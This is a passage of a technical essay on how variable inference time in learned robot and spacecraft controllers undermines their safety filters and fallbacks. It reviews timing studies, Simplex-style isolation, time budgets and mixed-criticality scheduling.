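*Space Processor Computation Time Analysis for Reinforcement Learning and Run Time Assurance Control Policies* (Dunlap, Hamilton and colleagues, 2024) gives much fuller results for a small neural network controller and its safety filter. The controller flies one spacecraft around another to inspect it, and the filter works like the arm's. The researchers ran both on a processor that tolerates some radiation, starting from states known to be safe.

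| Computation | Median | Longest run | First run, including compilation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network alone | 0.025 ms | 0.115 ms | 0.791 ms |
| Filter alone | 0.117 ms | 0.404 ms | Not applicable |
| Network and filter together | 0.144 ms | 1.998 ms | 0.320 ms |

On the spacecraft, the filter takes almost five times as long as the network it checks, whereas on the arm the filter takes 3 ms and the model takes 30 ms. A designer trying to save time on the spacecraft would look at the filter first, but would have no good reason to skip it. Dunlap and colleagues estimate that the spacecraft needs at most ten commands a second, and the two computations together usually use less than 0.2% of each 100 ms period.

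The network's first run took 32 times the median and almost seven times the longest later run. Dunlap and colleagues sensibly put first runs in a separate column, so readers can see the start-up delay and the maximum still describes later runs.

The last row shows the danger of treating an observed maximum as a WCET. When the two computations ran together, one run took 1.998 ms, almost four times the sum of their separate maxima (0.115 + 0.404 = 0.519 ms). The medians add up almost exactly, so the combined program was not much slower in general, but its longest run included a delay that did not occur in either separate test.

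Another filter in the study, which predicts the spacecraft's next state, took far longer in its slowest runs. It relies on a nonlinear solver, which searches for an answer by repeated attempts and may need very many. Dunlap and colleagues paired the filter with two networks that receive different numbers of inputs, and started the runs from states that might not be safe.

| Network | Median, with the nonlinear filter | Longest run |
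|---|---|---|
| 11 inputs | 3.6 ms | 11.6 ms |
| 6 inputs | 3.8 ms | 34.8 s |

The filter's longest run was 3,000 times as long with the second network as with the first, though the median barely changed. An engineer who had tested only the first network might have concluded that the filter always finishes within 12 ms. Dunlap and colleagues explain that the solver finishes sooner when the proposed command is already safe. In some other tests, the solver reached its 60-second time limit without finishing.

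On a Jetson Orin Nano, the simpler filter took a median of 4.4 ms, but one of 1,000 runs took 148 ms. Dunlap and colleagues conclude from their maxima that this filter could run at 10 Hz on every processor they tested, but that run exceeds the 100 ms that 10 Hz allows. In their discussion, they quote maxima for the filters only from states known to be safe. The slow run came from the states that might be unsafe, where a filter is most needed.

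### What 10,000 runs can show

Suppose the designer runs the arm's model 10,000 times and it never takes longer than 34 ms. If each run is independent and has a probability $p$ of overrunning, the chance of seeing no overruns in $n$ runs is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest rate that the test leaves open at 95% confidence:

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

For 10,000 runs, $p$ is about 3 in 10,000. The arm has 72,000 periods an hour, so a test with no overruns still allows about 22 overruns an hour. The test takes just over eight minutes at 20 Hz.

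The same formula applies to an observed maximum. After 10,000 independent runs, the designer can be 95% confident that no more than 3 in 10,000 future runs will exceed the longest one so far. The formula doesn't show by how much they will exceed it. With fewer runs, the limit is higher. Dunlap and colleagues give 10,000 runs per row in their results but 1,000 in their description of the experiment, and with 1,000 the limit would be 3 in 1,000. Xu and colleagues timed at most 100 calls for each model, and with 100 the limit would be 3 in 100.

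The designer needs to test the arm for three hours without an overrun to rule out an average of one an hour, and for three years to rule out an average of one a year. Frequent overruns are much easier to measure. If 2,160 of 216,000 independent runs are late, the true rate is almost certainly close to 1%. A test of a few hours can therefore support a rule that tolerates occasional late runs, but it can't show that the model never takes longer than, say, 120 ms.

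Real runs are seldom independent, because late runs tend to come in bursts. A burst can be caused by a crowded scene, a backup program, or a computer that stays hot for minutes. Suppose each scene in front of the arm lasts five seconds, or 100 periods, and the model is slow either throughout a scene or not at all. Then 10,000 consecutive runs cover only 100 scenes. If none of them is slow, up to 3% of all scenes could still be slow. This is again about 22 an hour, but each slow scene causes 100 late runs in a row.

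The formula also assumes that the test images resemble those the arm will encounter in use. Timing one image 10,000 times shows how much the computer's speed varies, but little about the effect of a crowded table. Random inputs may be too easy or too hard, and recordings from a tidy laboratory will contain few of the scenes that slow the model down. If the test contains no crowded tables, more runs won't show how long the model takes to process one.

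### A measurement procedure

The following procedure would give the arm's designer usable figures.

1. Fix the set-up before timing anything. This includes the computer, clock speeds, power mode, software versions and number format. After each optimisation, test the robot's behaviour again as well as its speed. Xu and colleagues found that compiling π0.5 could reverse a gripper command.

2. Time the whole path from the camera image to the command, and record each stage separately so that the cause of a delay is visible. A GPU often works in the background after the program has moved on, so the timer must wait for it to finish. Otherwise the measured time may be far too short.

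3. Record first runs separately. Then run the model with every permitted instruction, or at least every permitted length, before the arm is allowed to move.

4. Use long, unbroken recordings from the real workplace. Add inputs chosen to be slow, such as a table crowded with objects or the longest instruction. If the model writes tokens, set a maximum number and time a run that reaches it.

5. Run everything else at the same time, including the filter, the detector, the judge and the logging. Continue for several hours so that the computer reaches its normal working temperature, and repeat the test in any power-saving mode the arm may use.

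6. Keep every time, in order. Report the number of runs, the median, the 99th and 99.9th percentiles, the maximum, the share of runs over 34 ms and the longest unbroken series of late runs. Calculate the limit of $3/n$ only if there were no overruns, and count scenes instead of runs if slow runs come in groups.

7. Carry on recording once the arm is at work, and repeat the test after any change to the model, the software or the computer. If the arm begins to overrun more often than it did in the test, the test no longer represents the work, and the designer should withdraw any permission to skip checks that relied on it.

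## How variable inference time undermines the checks

### The checks get only the time that is left

Suppose the arm's model takes 30 ms at the median and 45 ms at the 99th percentile. A median cycle leaves enough time for the filter and the detector. When the model takes 45 ms, the camera and the outgoing command use up the rest of the period. One cycle in a hundred is at least this slow, so in at least 720 cycles an hour the arm has no time for its 3 ms filter, let alone one that needs 10 ms. The true number is higher, because the 3 ms filter stops fitting once the model takes more than 42 ms.

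The filter checks the model's command, so it can't start until the model finishes. Every extra millisecond the model takes leaves the filter one millisecond less before the deadline.

Published filters can be much slower than the arm's. *Your Model Already Knows* (Park, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a filter for VLA models that finds every object in the camera image, identifies the robot's target, and keeps the gripper away from the rest. The check takes 49.3 ms on average, including 11.4 ms for the final calculation of a safe command. The control period is 50 ms, so the average leaves 0.7 ms for variation, and the paper gives no percentiles. The model takes 243 ms to produce eight actions, or about 30 ms per action. The model and the filter ran on separate GPUs. They would need about 80 ms per action if they ran one after the other on a single processor.

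### A punctual verdict about an old scene

A check can meet its deadline and still approve a command for a scene that has changed. Liu and Thapa Magar (2026), in *When Delay Meets Drift*, define the age of an action as the time from the camera image to the moment the robot carries out the action. Action chunks increase this age, because the later actions in a chunk have to wait their turn. If the model takes $L$ and the control period is $T$, the age of an action with $i$ others ahead of it in the chunk is

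$$A_i = L + iT.$$

Suppose the arm used a slower model that took 200 ms and returned eight actions. The image behind the first action would be 200 ms old when the arm executed it, and 550 ms old by the last. At a closing speed of 1.0 m/s, the arm and the worker's hand come 55 cm closer in that time, and in the earlier example they were only 30 cm apart. If the software checks the whole chunk when it arrives, it checks the last command against an image that will be more than half a second old when the arm moves. If the model then takes 300 ms, the image is another 100 ms older for every action. A count of missed deadlines may not reveal this delay, because the arm still has commands left over from the previous chunk and receives one every 50 ms.

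*Understanding Asynchronous Inference Methods for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) lists two related problems with computing one chunk while executing another. The new chunk may not join smoothly onto the old one, and the robot can't adapt the actions it has already committed to. Generating several candidate chunks and picking the best could serve as a check, but *PACT-VLA* (2026) points out that some systems that do this rank the candidates using the image from before the calculation began, so the selection relies on the same outdated scene.

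Park and colleagues tested how old information affects a safety filter. In some of their simulated tasks the obstacle stayed still, and in others it moved for 1.5 seconds. They compared their own filter, which locates obstacles at every step, with one that locates them only at the start. The second filter imitates designs that find obstacles with a vision-language model, which is too slow to run at every step. The table gives the share of episodes with a collision, averaged over four groups of tasks.

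| Obstacle | No filter | Located once | Located at every step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Still, close to the target | 88% | 18% | 24% |
| Moving | 76% | 71% | 27% |

With a still obstacle, the filter with old information did slightly better, partly because the simulator gave it the exact starting position. It was almost useless when the obstacle moved. In one group of tasks, collisions were about as common with it (90.5%) as with no filter (90.0%). This is an extreme case, since the information could be many seconds old, but the filter's calculation ran at every step, so the problem would not have appeared in a log of its deadlines.

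Delays of a few hundred milliseconds can be harmless or very harmful, depending on the situation. Liu and Thapa Magar ran 4,000 simulated episodes with the VLA model π0.5, adding delays of up to 400 ms and rotating the camera by up to 60° from the view the model was trained on. They counted a safety violation whenever the robot pushed an object that wasn't part of the task more than 2 cm, or pressed on such an object, a fixture or the table with a force of more than 150 newtons.

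| Camera view | Violations, no delay | Violations, 400 ms delay |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 4.5% | 8.0% |
| Rotated by 60° | 21.5% | 58.5% |

The delay added 3.5 percentage points in the normal view and 37 in the rotated one. The proposed explanation is that the delay and the rotated view each use up some of the robot's safety margin, and harm occurs only when the margin runs out. An engineer who tested the delay in the normal view, and the rotated view on a fast computer, would badly underestimate their combined effect.

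This weakens the case for skipping the arm's detector of unfamiliar inputs when the model is slow. A slow model does the most harm when the camera view is strange, which is what the detector is meant to notice. Agia's monitor of erratic behaviour may not be an adequate substitute. Successive chunks disagreed more as the camera rotated, but within any one view, the amount of disagreement did not predict which episodes the delay would harm. Liu and Thapa Magar used fixed delays and ran no safety checks, so their experiment doesn't measure the effect of skipping one.

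The age of an observation in milliseconds is also an incomplete measure of how outdated it is, because a faster robot carries out more actions in the same time. Jung and colleagues made robots request each new chunk earlier while carrying out actions faster, and task success fell by up to 56 percentage points. Based on their formula and timings for one model, GR00T N1.6 on an RTX 4090, the image was about 214 ms old when a new chunk began under both the most cautious and the most aggressive settings. But in that time the robot had carried out two actions under the cautious setting and eight under the aggressive one. A limit on the age of an observation should therefore be stricter when the robot moves faster.

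Delay has similar effects in self-driving cars. *Multi-Resolution End-to-End Deep Neural Network for Optimizing Latency-Accuracy Tradeoff in Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports collision rates of at most 25% with added delays of up to 100 ms, but between 83% and 100% with 200 ms. These delays were constant, so the result doesn't show that a single slow run would cause a crash. Delay can also keep an alarm from going off in time. *LAVQA* (2025) describes a scenario in which, with delays of 300 ms or more, the car's estimated collision risk started to rise but did not reach the "high risk" threshold before the collision.

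### One processor for the model and its checks

Robots often have a single GPU or similar accelerator, which the model shares with other software. Song, Chen and colleagues (2026) simulated such a robot in *Selective ROM Weight Storage for Responsive LLM Control on Edge Robots*. Its accelerator ran both an 8-billion-parameter language model, which planned the task, and a small controller that had to send motor commands at regular intervals. The controller missed 74% of its deadlines.

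The controller was waiting for the language model, which ran in long blocks that the accelerator could not interrupt. Song and colleagues then simulated much faster memory for part of the model, which shortened the blocks, but the controller still missed 72% of its deadlines. The misses disappeared only when they also split the blocks so that the controller could run between the pieces, and replaced some of the model's token-by-token decisions with a single calculation.

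The controller that missed these deadlines was the fallback, which takes over when the model's decision is late or fails a check. A safety check may run late if a fallback can act on time in its place. But if both run on one accelerator, a busy model can delay the fallback as well as the check. The arm avoids this because its watchdog runs on separate hardware and triggers the brakes directly. The 74% comes from a simulation of the hardware in which nothing could interrupt the model, so other robots may do much better.

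The same problem occurs on real robot computers. *Resource-Aware VLA-MPC Co-Location for Efficient Embodied AI* (Guo, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports that existing systems with a small GPU generally run the VLA model and the low-level controller in turn, which makes the controller miss deadlines. This controller turns the model's actions into motor signals while respecting the motors' limits and avoiding obstacles, so it performs some of the functions of a safety filter. It may have to run every 2 ms, or 500 times a second, which it can't do while it waits for a model that takes tens of milliseconds. The controller also needs substantial computation. In one of the paper's examples on a Jetson Orin, it took 43% of the total time and the model took 57%.

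Sharing hardware doesn't always cause delays. In *Architectural Isolation as a Timing Safety Primitive for Edge AI Medical Devices*, Swami (2026) ran a small image-recognition network on a Jetson computer while other programs kept the machine busy. On the main processor, the average inference time rose from 14.5 ms to 104 ms, and the 99th percentile reached 165 ms, against a limit of 100 ms. On the GPU, inference time stayed below 11 ms under the same load. Swami reports that running up to four other networks on the GPU didn't affect its timing.

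That is good evidence that a small check can run reliably beside other small networks. It is weaker evidence about a check that has to share a GPU with a VLA model, since the network took only 11 ms and a VLA model may take hundreds. In Swami's results for the main processor, the network's answers were as good under load as without it, so an engineer who tested only accuracy would have approved a check that was usually close to its deadline or past it.

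Even a GPU that runs only one model depends on the main processor to start its work. In *GPU-resident Execution for Timing-predictable Sensor Processing Systems* (2026), background programs on the main processor occasionally caused very long delays but hardly changed typical times. The delays disappeared when the GPU managed its own work.

Adding more checks can make the competition worse. *Performance Isolation for Inference Processes in Edge GPU Systems* (Martín, Flich and Hernández, 2026) describes official guidance that recommends running several different networks on the same input and letting them vote. Voting may catch one network's mistake, but it also puts several networks on the processor. Martín and colleagues found that a designer can reserve some of a Jetson's computing units for each network, but the networks still share its memory, so one can still slow another down.

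### Slow runs and dangerous scenes

Some models take longer to process a crowded table than an empty one. With such a model, a rule that skips checks whenever the model is late will skip them mostly when the table is crowded, which is probably when moving the arm is more dangerous.

Suppose, as a made-up example, that the model is late in 1% of periods. Crowded scenes account for 5% of all periods but 80% of the late ones, and danger is ten times as likely in a crowded period as in any other. The rule then skips the checks in 16% of crowded periods and 0.2% of the rest. It skips them in 5.7% of the periods in which danger arises, almost six times the overall rate of 1% that a designer would see in the log.

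Measurements show that some object detectors, such as Faster R-CNN, take longer the more objects they find. *CorrectionPlanner* (2026) presents a driving model that makes another plan, up to five times, whenever it judges that its own plan would lead to a collision, so planning takes longer when it sees danger. Planning takes 0.36 s without corrections and averages 0.43 s with the recommended settings, but it takes 1.16 s when the threshold for rejecting a plan is so low that the model rejects every one. The researchers varied this threshold, not the danger of the scenes, so the link between danger and planning time is inferred from how the planner works.

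For other systems, the link between demanding scenes and slower inference is a guess. *FactorDrive* (2026) describes a driving model that reasons in more steps when a scene demands it and takes 3.46 s on average. Its developers say only that differences in output length "may" explain part of the variation in time. *RAMS* (2026) presents software that switches between small and large detection models, but fixes its choice when it detects vulnerable road users such as pedestrians. Its developers expect this to produce more slow runs in busy streets, but their test recording contained almost no vulnerable road users.

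There is also evidence against a general link between crowded scenes and slower inference. *From Marginal to Joint Predictions* (2025) measured how the number of road users and lanes affected the running time of several traffic-prediction models. The effect was marginal for most models, though one slowed noticeably as road users were added. A designer who uses a VLA model with steady timing, such as π0.5, also has less reason to worry about crowded scenes slowing the model itself.

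The filter may still slow down. Dunlap and colleagues' spacecraft filters had their slowest runs when the starting state might be unsafe, which is the most direct measurement of a check taking longer when there is more danger. Park and colleagues' filter adds a constraint for each obstacle, so it presumably takes longer on a crowded table too, but they report only an average. None of these studies counted how often a robot skipped a check in a dangerous scene. Crowding could plausibly delay a check so much that the robot skips it, but this is an inference that a designer should test on the actual machine.

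### Checks that are learned models themselves

The arm's filter uses a formula for what is safe, but an engineer can't easily write a formula for every danger. In *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters*, Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2026) trained a filter that takes instructions in words, such as "avoid the wine bottle". It runs the camera images and the instruction through the vision-language part of π0.5. A small network then scores the proposed action for safety, and if the score is too low, another small network supplies a safer action.

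This takes about 43 ms, almost all of it in the vision-language part. In a slower mode, the filter generates up to 200 alternative actions, scores them all, and picks the safe one closest to the original. That takes about 220 ms, more than four times the 50 ms control period. The delay did no harm in the experiments because the simulator waited for the filter to finish. On the arm at 1.0 m/s, 220 ms is more than the 200 ms the hazard allows for detection and decision combined.

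Tabbara and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, but they used the slow mode for their main results. With camera images as input, the slow mode reduced collisions from 76% to 46% in a task where the robot had to pick up an object, and from 84% to 72% in a wiping task. The fast mode did slightly better in both tasks, with 44% and 66%, although it was worse at stacking blocks. So the filter's benefit doesn't depend on the slow mode, but the main results come from a mode that is too slow to run on a real robot.

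Even the fast mode would be hard to fit into the arm's loop. Adding its 43 ms to the 30 ms for the arm's model and 5 ms for the camera and command would bring a cycle to 78 ms. The 43 ms is an average over 100 steps on an H100, a powerful data-centre GPU, and the robot's controller was a hand-written program that took less than half a millisecond.

Large models that judge a scene in words are slower still. *LSRE* (2025) tested one on a remote server as a safety check for a car. It took 2.9 s at the median and 3.7 s at the 95th percentile, including the network connection. A small neural network trained with the large model's guidance took 9.4 ms and 11.9 ms at the same percentiles. Learned checks can therefore be fast enough for a 50 ms loop, but both sets of figures come from only 100 runs.

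### A hard deadline with no known bound

Suppose a walking robot relies on a learned filter and has no safe default action. The filter's deadline is hard, because a late verdict can make the robot fall on someone. To show that the filter meets its deadline, the designer needs an upper bound on its running time, but nobody has a useful one for a large network on a GPU. A bound presumably exists if the network has a fixed size, but there may be none if the check can write an answer of unlimited length.

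Nobody can show that such a computation will always meet a hard deadline. *Real-Time Neural Network Inference on a Custom RISC-V Multicore Vector Processor* (2024) noted that certification calls for worst-case timing analysis, while GPUs are built for average speed and have features that make the analysis harder. In 2026, Martín and colleagues still described timing guarantees on a busy GPU as particularly challenging.

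Calling the deadline hard is still correct, because missing it is dangerous whether or not engineers can prove that the controller will meet it. But someone who reads "hard deadline: 50 ms" in a specification may assume that an engineer has verified the timing, when the engineer has only written down a requirement.

Requiring certainty that a check will finish on time is arguably too strict. Engineers accept brakes and processors that can fail, provided failures are rare enough. They could likewise accept rare late verdicts by using a probabilistic bound, which is a time that the check exceeds with no more than some very small probability.

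The probability that a check will exceed its time bound is hard to establish. If a check exceeds its bound once in a billion runs, this will happen about once every 1.6 years on a robot running at 20 Hz. To confirm that rate by counting, an engineer would need about 3 billion independent runs without an overrun, which would take almost five years. Engineers therefore fit a statistical curve to the longest times in a shorter test and extend it to much rarer events. *Generalized Inequality-based Approach for Probabilistic WCET Estimation* (2025) is one of many papers on such estimates, and cites others on their open problems and their weaknesses on multicore processors.

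Extending the curve works only if the machine keeps behaving as it did in the test. *Edge-Inference Governors Need Memory-Clock State* (2026) shows what can happen when it doesn't. With all clock speeds fixed, the running times looked ideal for a probabilistic bound, with the 99.99th percentile at most 10% above the median in tests of 100,000 runs. The researchers then used a timing model fitted at one memory speed to choose a GPU speed for a computer whose memory was running more slowly. That computer missed between 25% and 28% of its deadlines, and a smaller one missed all of them. After the researchers refitted the model at the correct memory speed, less than 1% of deadlines were missed.

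The method in that experiment was designed to pick the slowest GPU speed expected to meet the deadline, with a margin of only 3.5%, so a more cautious designer would have missed fewer deadlines. But a power-saving mode can change the memory speed in the same way. Updating the estimate from recent runs doesn't always help either. *DARIS* (2025) predicts a network's longest running time from its last five runs, and in one heavily shared set-up the real time often exceeded the prediction.

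The probability that a check is late also has to be estimated for dangerous periods specifically. A check that is late in 1% of all periods may be late in 5.7% of the dangerous ones, as in the crowded-table example, and the second figure determines how many people get hurt. If an attacker can cause slowdowns, any probability estimated from ordinary operation is irrelevant.

A probabilistic bound is therefore good enough for the arm's filter as long as the arm still brakes by default. If the estimate is wrong, the arm brakes more often than expected, which inconveniences its owner. The same mistake would make the walking robot fall. Its designer would need a bound that holds in every power mode, with all the other software running, and in dangerous scenes specifically. Nobody has published such a bound for a large learned filter.

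## Arranging the system so that essential checks always run

Engineers can't yet guarantee how long a large learned model will take, but they can often arrange the rest of the machine so that people stay safe when the model is late. They usually separate the essential checks from the model first, then reserve time for anything that still has to share a processor, and only then consider running a check less often. Each step adds expense, reduces performance or takes engineering time.

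### A simple controller beside the learned one

The best-known form of separation is the Simplex architecture. A high-performance controller that does not have to be trusted normally drives the machine. A monitor selects whether that controller or a safe one, simple enough to verify, is in charge. *The use of the Simplex architecture to enhance safety* (Nesti, Salamini and colleagues, 2026) traces the design to 1994, when engineers wanted to try out new controllers on safety-critical machines. Lui Sha's 2001 paper, "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity", gives a general account of it. Crenshaw (2008) describes it as a way to combine two algorithms so that a system keeps the safety of one and gains the features of the other.

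Sorting a list is a simple example. Suppose an engineer has a fast new sorting program that may contain mistakes, and a slow one that has been proved correct. The system runs the new program and tests whether its output is in order and contains the same items as the original list. If the test fails, the system uses the slow program instead, so the final list is always correct, however bad the new program is.

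Controllers are harder to protect in this way because a machine can't undo a bad movement. The monitor has to switch to the safe controller while recovery is still possible, so the designer must work out in advance which states the safe controller can recover from. A cautious estimate makes the monitor switch more often than necessary, which sacrifices some of the learned controller's performance.

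For the robot arm, the safe controller can simply apply the brakes. A walking robot needs one that can recover its balance from every posture the monitor allows, and writing that controller may be most of the work.

### Isolation on one chip

The surest way to isolate the safe controller is to give it a separate computer, but this adds weight and uses more power. Nesti and colleagues instead put both controllers on one chip, using a hypervisor, which is software that divides a computer into virtual machines. One virtual machine runs Linux and the neural network on three processors. The other runs the safe controller and the monitor on one processor, with a small real-time operating system. The hypervisor also divides up the cache and limits each virtual machine's use of memory, so a busy neural network has less effect on the safe controller and the monitor.

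Only the safe side can access the sensors and the motor. It exchanges messages with the network, sending the machine's state and receiving a command, so Linux can't send anything to the motor directly, even if it crashes.

Nesti and colleagues tested the design on a Furuta pendulum, with a network of only 769 parameters. The monitor runs every 2 ms and computes an instability index, $x^T P x$, where $x$ contains the pendulum's angles and speeds. The matrix $P$ is chosen so that the safe controller can recover from any state with an index below 1. The monitor switches to the safe controller when the index reaches 1, and back to the network when it falls to 0.1. It also tests whether the network has delivered a fresh command, so a late command can trigger the same switch as a dangerous state.

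Over 10,000 samples, computing the index never took more than 0.0004 ms. The whole path through the network and back took between 0.29 and 3.98 ms, against a deadline of 4 ms. At one sample every 4 ms, the test covers only 40 seconds of operation, so the network could easily be late in longer use. If it were, the monitor and the safe controller would still run.

Nesti and colleagues acknowledge a gap in the guarantee. A single bad command could push the pendulum out of the recoverable region before the monitor's next run, so the monitor should test the predicted next state instead of the present one. They left this out because time was short and their estimate of the region was cautious, and the problem never occurred in their experiments. Isolation can also add delay because each device belongs to one side. If the arm's filter and its VLA model both need the camera, one side has to pass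 images to the other.

### A filter running beside a VLA model

*Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* (Agarwal, 2026) applies a similar separation to a robot arm controlled by π0.5. The model runs on the graphics part of a laptop chip, and the filter on the main processor. The filter surrounds the gripper, wrist and forearm with five ellipsoids and keeps them away from another ellipsoid around an object the arm must not disturb.

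The slow work happens once, at the start of a task, when a vision-language model names the hazard and a detector locates it. After that, the software only tracks how far the object has moved in the camera image.

| Computation | How often | Median | 99th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety filter | every 50 ms | 2.0 ms | 2.2 ms |
| Tracking the object | every 250 ms | 3.1 ms | 3.6 ms |
| π0.5 | once per ten actions | 177.3 ms | not given |
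| Locating the object | once per task | 458 ms | 549 ms |
| Naming the object | once per task | 1,146 ms | 1,154 ms |

Agarwal cut the time for a call to π0.5 from 343 ms to 177.3 ms by removing a camera slot that had no camera, shortening the space for the instruction from 200 tokens to 64, and halving the number of refinement steps. Averaged over ten actions, the model, filter and tracking take 20.3 ms of each 50 ms period. But if the software waits until a chunk of ten actions is finished before calling the model again, the arm pauses for 177 ms after each chunk. The filter and the model don't run at the same time in this arrangement, so the filter's steady 2.2 ms might not hold if they did.

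The simulated tests included one condition with a still object and five with a moving one.

| Result | Without the filter | With the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Collision (the arm's task disturbed the object by more than 1 mm) | 65.62% | 27.27% |
| Collision with recorded contact between arm and object | 53.85% | 13.17% |
| Task completed | 62.93% | 61.38% |
| Task completed without a collision | 29.35% | 50.43% |

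These rates come from the original, slower version of the model. With the shortened version, the collision rate hardly changed in the one moving condition that Agarwal retested (22.92% against 22.44%), but the arm completed about 4 percentage points fewer tasks. Agarwal tested a real arm only 32 times. It touched the hazard in 3 of 16 attempts with the filter and 11 of 16 without it.

The filter clearly helps, but it still allowed collisions in more than a quarter of the simulated episodes. Some of the causes are unrelated to timing. In 6 of 624 episodes in one condition, for example, the software guarded the wrong object because the vision-language model had misnamed it. A more serious weakness appears when the calculation has no solution because no command satisfies all five constraints. The software then logs the problem and executes the model's original command. This is the "proceed unchecked"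 default, applied even though the filter has found no safe command. The arm's designer should make the software treat "no solution" as a missing verdict and brake the arm.

### Reserving time on a shared processor

If a robot has no processor to spare, the operating system can limit how long each program runs. In *Safety Enforcement for the Verification of Autonomous Systems*, de Niza, Andersson and Moreno explain that a program that overruns delays other programs and sends its own command late. A time budget solves the first problem, because the operating system pauses the program when its budget runs out.

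For the second problem, they reserve a little extra time for a temporal enforcer, a short piece of verified code that issues a safe command just before the deadline. If the program may run for $C$ and the enforcer needs at most $E$, the total budget is

$$B = C + E.$$

Suppose the arm's filter has 8 ms left before the deadline and a brake command takes 1 ms to issue. The operating system stops the filter after 7 ms and issues the brake command.

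de Niza and colleagues tried this on a small drone that had to stay inside a virtual fence. Their safety check used a logic solver, and they never obtained a guaranteed WCET for it. When the solver took too long, the enforcer made the drone hover, which kept it inside the fence. If the late program eventually finishes, its command relies on old sensor data, so the designer also has to decide whether to use or discard it.

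A GPU is harder to share because the software often can't interrupt a job once it has started. *TimeWall*, a framework for sharing processors and GPUs, gives each group of programs exclusive use of the hardware for a fixed slice of time. A GPU job may start only if it will finish before the slice ends. In *On the Necessity of Real-Time Principles in GPU-Driven Autonomous Robots*, Ali, Angelopoulos and colleagues tested TimeWall on a simulated drone flying fast through a forest. They added between one and ten extra copies of the drone's neural network, each running 15 times a second, and simulated about an hour of flight for each number of copies.

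As the number of copies grew, the drone crashed much more often with Linux's ordinary scheduler, while its crash rate with TimeWall stayed roughly constant. But when only a few copies were running, the drone crashed slightly more often with TimeWall than without it, because the flight software couldn't use time outside its slice. Ali and colleagues also had to rewrite the drone's Python code in C++.

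To use this method with a VLA model that takes 177 ms per call, the designer would have to split each call into shorter jobs, as Song and colleagues did, or move the checks elsewhere.

Reserving capacity also isn't enough if other work can go first. *Trusted Floors Under Untrusted Learners* (Tsai, 2026) studied this on servers that run language models, where a learned program decides which requests to accept. A simple guard reserves places for the essential requests and gives them priority. With the guard, all 2,880 essential requests in 40 runs met their deadlines, whereas 86% to 94% were late without it. In a separate overload test, removing the priority but keeping the reserved places made 71% of the essential requests late.

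Tsai also found that priority depends on correct labels. In another system, which ran requests strictly by priority, deliberately mislabelling five essential requests made all five late, although they had been on time before. A robot's learned controller should therefore have no influence over the priority of the checks that supervise it. A guard also cannot add capacity, so when the reserved work came to 119% of what the server could handle, 69% of the essential requests were late.

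### Choosing what to drop

Reserving time for a job requires a bound on how long it may take. Vestal (2007), in *Preemptive Scheduling of Multi-Criticality Systems with Varying Degrees of Execution Time Assurance*, conjectured that the more confidence an engineer needs in a bound, the larger it tends to be. He therefore gave each task several worst-case execution times, with different levels of confidence. This led to mixed-criticality scheduling. Guo (2018) explains in *Uniprocessor Mixed Criticality Scheduling* that less important tasks use the time that important ones leave over, and that the scheduler may drop them when an important task runs longer than usual.

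Suppose the arm's filter and detector share a processor that can give them 12 ms in each period. In tests the filter never takes more than 3 ms, but the designer will rely only on a bound of 10 ms. The detector takes 8 ms. Under a traditional analysis, the two checks need 18 ms, so the processor is too slow. In a mixed-criticality design, the filter runs first. If it finishes within 3 ms, both checks fit in 11 ms. If it takes longer, the scheduler drops the detector, and the filter can use its full 10 ms.

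The designer avoids buying a faster processor, but the detector now doesn't run whenever the filter is slow. Some filters are slowest near danger, which could be a bad time to lose the detector. The design is still safe if the arm brakes when the detector gives no verdict. If the arm proceeds instead, the check is skipped under a rule that nobody wrote down. Some later versions of mixed-criticality scheduling give less important tasks reduced service instead of dropping them. On the arm, the detector might run every third period.

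A common objection is that criticality differs from urgency. Suppose a test of the arm's brakes takes 40 ms and must finish every 500 ms, while a routine that smooths the arm's motion takes 3 ms and must finish every 10 ms. If the brake test goes first because it is more critical, it occupies the processor for 40 ms and the smoothing routine misses four deadlines in a row. If the smoothing routine goes first, it meets every deadline and the brake test still finishes after 58 ms.

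Rate-monotonic scheduling gives priority to tasks with shorter periods. De Niza and colleagues cite Liu and Layland's result that every task meets its deadline under this scheme if the tasks together need less than about 69% of the processor. The tasks here need 38%, so the designer should order them by deadline and use criticality to choose what to drop when the work doesn't fit. The smoothing routine also needs a time budget, or a bug in it could delay the brake test indefinitely.

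### Doing only the essential part of a check

The software can sometimes drop part of a check instead of the whole check. Jane Liu and her colleagues developed this idea in the 1980s and 1990s as imprecise computation. They divided a task into a mandatory part, which produces an acceptable result by the deadline, and an optional part, which improves the result while time remains. The scheduler has to guarantee time only for the mandatory parts.

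A safety filter has a mandatory part, finding a safe command, and an optional part, finding the safe command closest to the model's. The filter in *Compute-Constrained Safety Filters with Neuromorphic Event Triggering* (Ogri, Owolabi and colleagues, 2026) may stop early with a command that satisfies the safety condition but isn't the closest. The arm would then move less efficiently but just as safely. The method works only if the solver has found a safe command by the time it has to stop.

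Other checks are harder to cut short. If a program searching an image for hands stops halfway, it may miss a hand in the part it hasn't searched. An unfinished search can return "unsafe" if it has found a hand, but otherwise it must return "no verdict" rather than "safe".

The optional part may also add very little. In two of the tasks Tabbara and colleagues tested, their filter's slow search for a better command prevented no more collisions than its fast mode. A designer should measure what the extra work achieves before reserving any time for it.

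### A learned scheduler with a proven schedule behind it

A learned model can produce the schedule. In *Hard and Soft Real-Time DNN Inference Scheduling on Heterogeneous Multi-Accelerator Systems*, Blanco, Russo and colleagues (2026) trained such a model to divide neural-network jobs among six accelerators of different types and sizes. Some jobs had hard deadlines and others had soft ones.

Before the system starts, ordinary software computes a reference schedule for the hard jobs alone, which meets every hard deadline even if each job takes its worst-case time. While the system is running, the learned scheduler proposes what to do next, normally every 5 ms. A checking program accepts the proposal only if it meets two main conditions. By the end of the proposed stretch, the system must have completed all the hard work that the reference schedule would have completed by then, and the proposal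 must not delay the start of any remaining hard work. If the proposal fails the check, the system follows the reference schedule for that stretch and discards the proposed soft work. Either way, the system can still return to the reference schedule afterwards, so it always has a way to meet the remaining hard deadlines.

With this protection, Blanco and colleagues recorded no missed hard deadlines. The learned scheduler also met 98% of the soft deadlines under a moderate load. When soft requests arrived four times as often, it met 81%, compared with 60% for the best alternative.

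They then removed the protection. The learned scheduler met 99.8% of the hard deadlines by itself, and most of the other schedulers did far worse. At that rate, an arm with 72,000 deadlines an hour would miss 144 of them. The hard deadlines were no longer guaranteed, even though the learned scheduler had rarely needed the protection.

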